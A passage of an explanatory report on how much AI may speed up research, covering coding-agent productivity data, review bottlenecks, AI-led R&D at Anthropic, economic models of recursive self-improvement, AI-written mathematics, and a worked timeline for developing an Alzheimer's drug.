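|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 per cent rise in commits led to only 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps rose moderately across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to find and adopt good ones.

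Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In Jones's formula this corresponds to a θ of −3, a much tighter bottleneck than −1. At −3, AI that does 90 per cent of human tasks infinitely well speeds up progress about 37-fold instead of 225-fold, and AI that takes over a quarter of the tasks speeds it up 2.5-fold instead of fourfold. The two models differ in structure, so this is only a rough comparison.

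Neither study measured research itself, and the bottleneck they found is not permanent. People review code because they don't yet trust AI to review it. If AI becomes reliable enough, reviews could take seconds. But research on apple trees would still have to wait for the trees to fruit, however much AI improves.

### AI research inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI report much greater changes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about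 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Even if the 26 per cent needed no supervision and cost nothing, Jones's formula with θ at −1 would limit the speed-up to about fourfold. The measurement is also new and has no agreed standard. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

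Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen steadily since 2024, and its pace has not doubled so far. This evidence isn't decisive, because companies developed most of the models in the index before AI was leading much of the work.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning it would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: how much better algorithms get when research effort rises, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms improve the model. Progress is self-sustaining if the product is greater than one.

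With the available data, the condition requires each extra point on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and has been rising. The index goes up by about 15 points a year, so research productivity would grow three- to fourfold in a year at 9 per cent a point, and eightfold at 15 per cent.

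The estimate of 9 per cent is based on AI companies' reports of how much the tools help their engineers. It is too high if those reports are exaggerated, as the gains in shipped software suggest they could be. It may also be too low, because it leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that AI's skill at choosing experiments doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, or about 16 per cent a point. That gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If the two effects can simply be added together, the loop becomes self-sustaining once that share reaches roughly 40 per cent.

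Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration could also be short or narrow. If two processes each use half of a model's computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the model becomes only about twice as efficient until someone improves the other. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

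### Mathematics without experiments

Jones expects that very capable AI could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics, because nearly all of the work is thinking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is safer to treat them as claims until mathematicians have checked them. Even with a Lean proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is worth having.

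The release is still the best example of research that AI can speed up without waiting for the physical world. But even here, the slow step seems to be moving from finding results to checking and understanding them. Lean can do much of the checking, but a drug company has no comparable way to show by calculation alone that a new medicine is safe.

### Estimating the time for one technology

Since the fixed share differs so much between fields, an average speed-up for all technology may be of little use. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes estimating one technology at a time by defining it concretely, stating what AI can do and how much AI there is, and then working out how long development would take. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found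 that it could double in size within weeks.

Epoch argues that an estimate for AI at the level of top human experts is useful even if nobody can predict what a much more intelligent AI would do, because if a billion expert-level AIs could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. It also cites past predictions that proved correct, though it admits that it picked them to make the point. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

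One hypothetical example is a drug that halves the rate at which people at high risk develop Alzheimer's disease. In this example, AI thinks 100 times faster than today's researchers and robots run the laboratories, but animals and people develop at their usual pace. The durations in the table are assumed, not measured.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing the drug | 5 | 0.5 |
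| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small trials in people | 2 | 1 |
| Recruiting for the main trial | 1 | 0.5 |
| Following the participants | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis and approval | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 14 | 6.75 |

The drug arrives about twice as fast, but patients might gain much more than that because AI could develop hundreds of drugs side by side. Still, if each generation of drugs depends on results from the previous generation's main trial, a century's worth of generations would take about 48 years. If a blood test could show after one year whether a drug was working, each generation would take 3.75 years, and a century's worth would take about 27.

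For a tenfold speed-up, the whole process would have to take 17 months. Researchers would then need a test that shows within a few months who will develop dementia years later. To confirm that such a test works, they would have to wait to see who develops dementia, unless they could check it on stored blood samples from earlier studies where the outcomes are already known.
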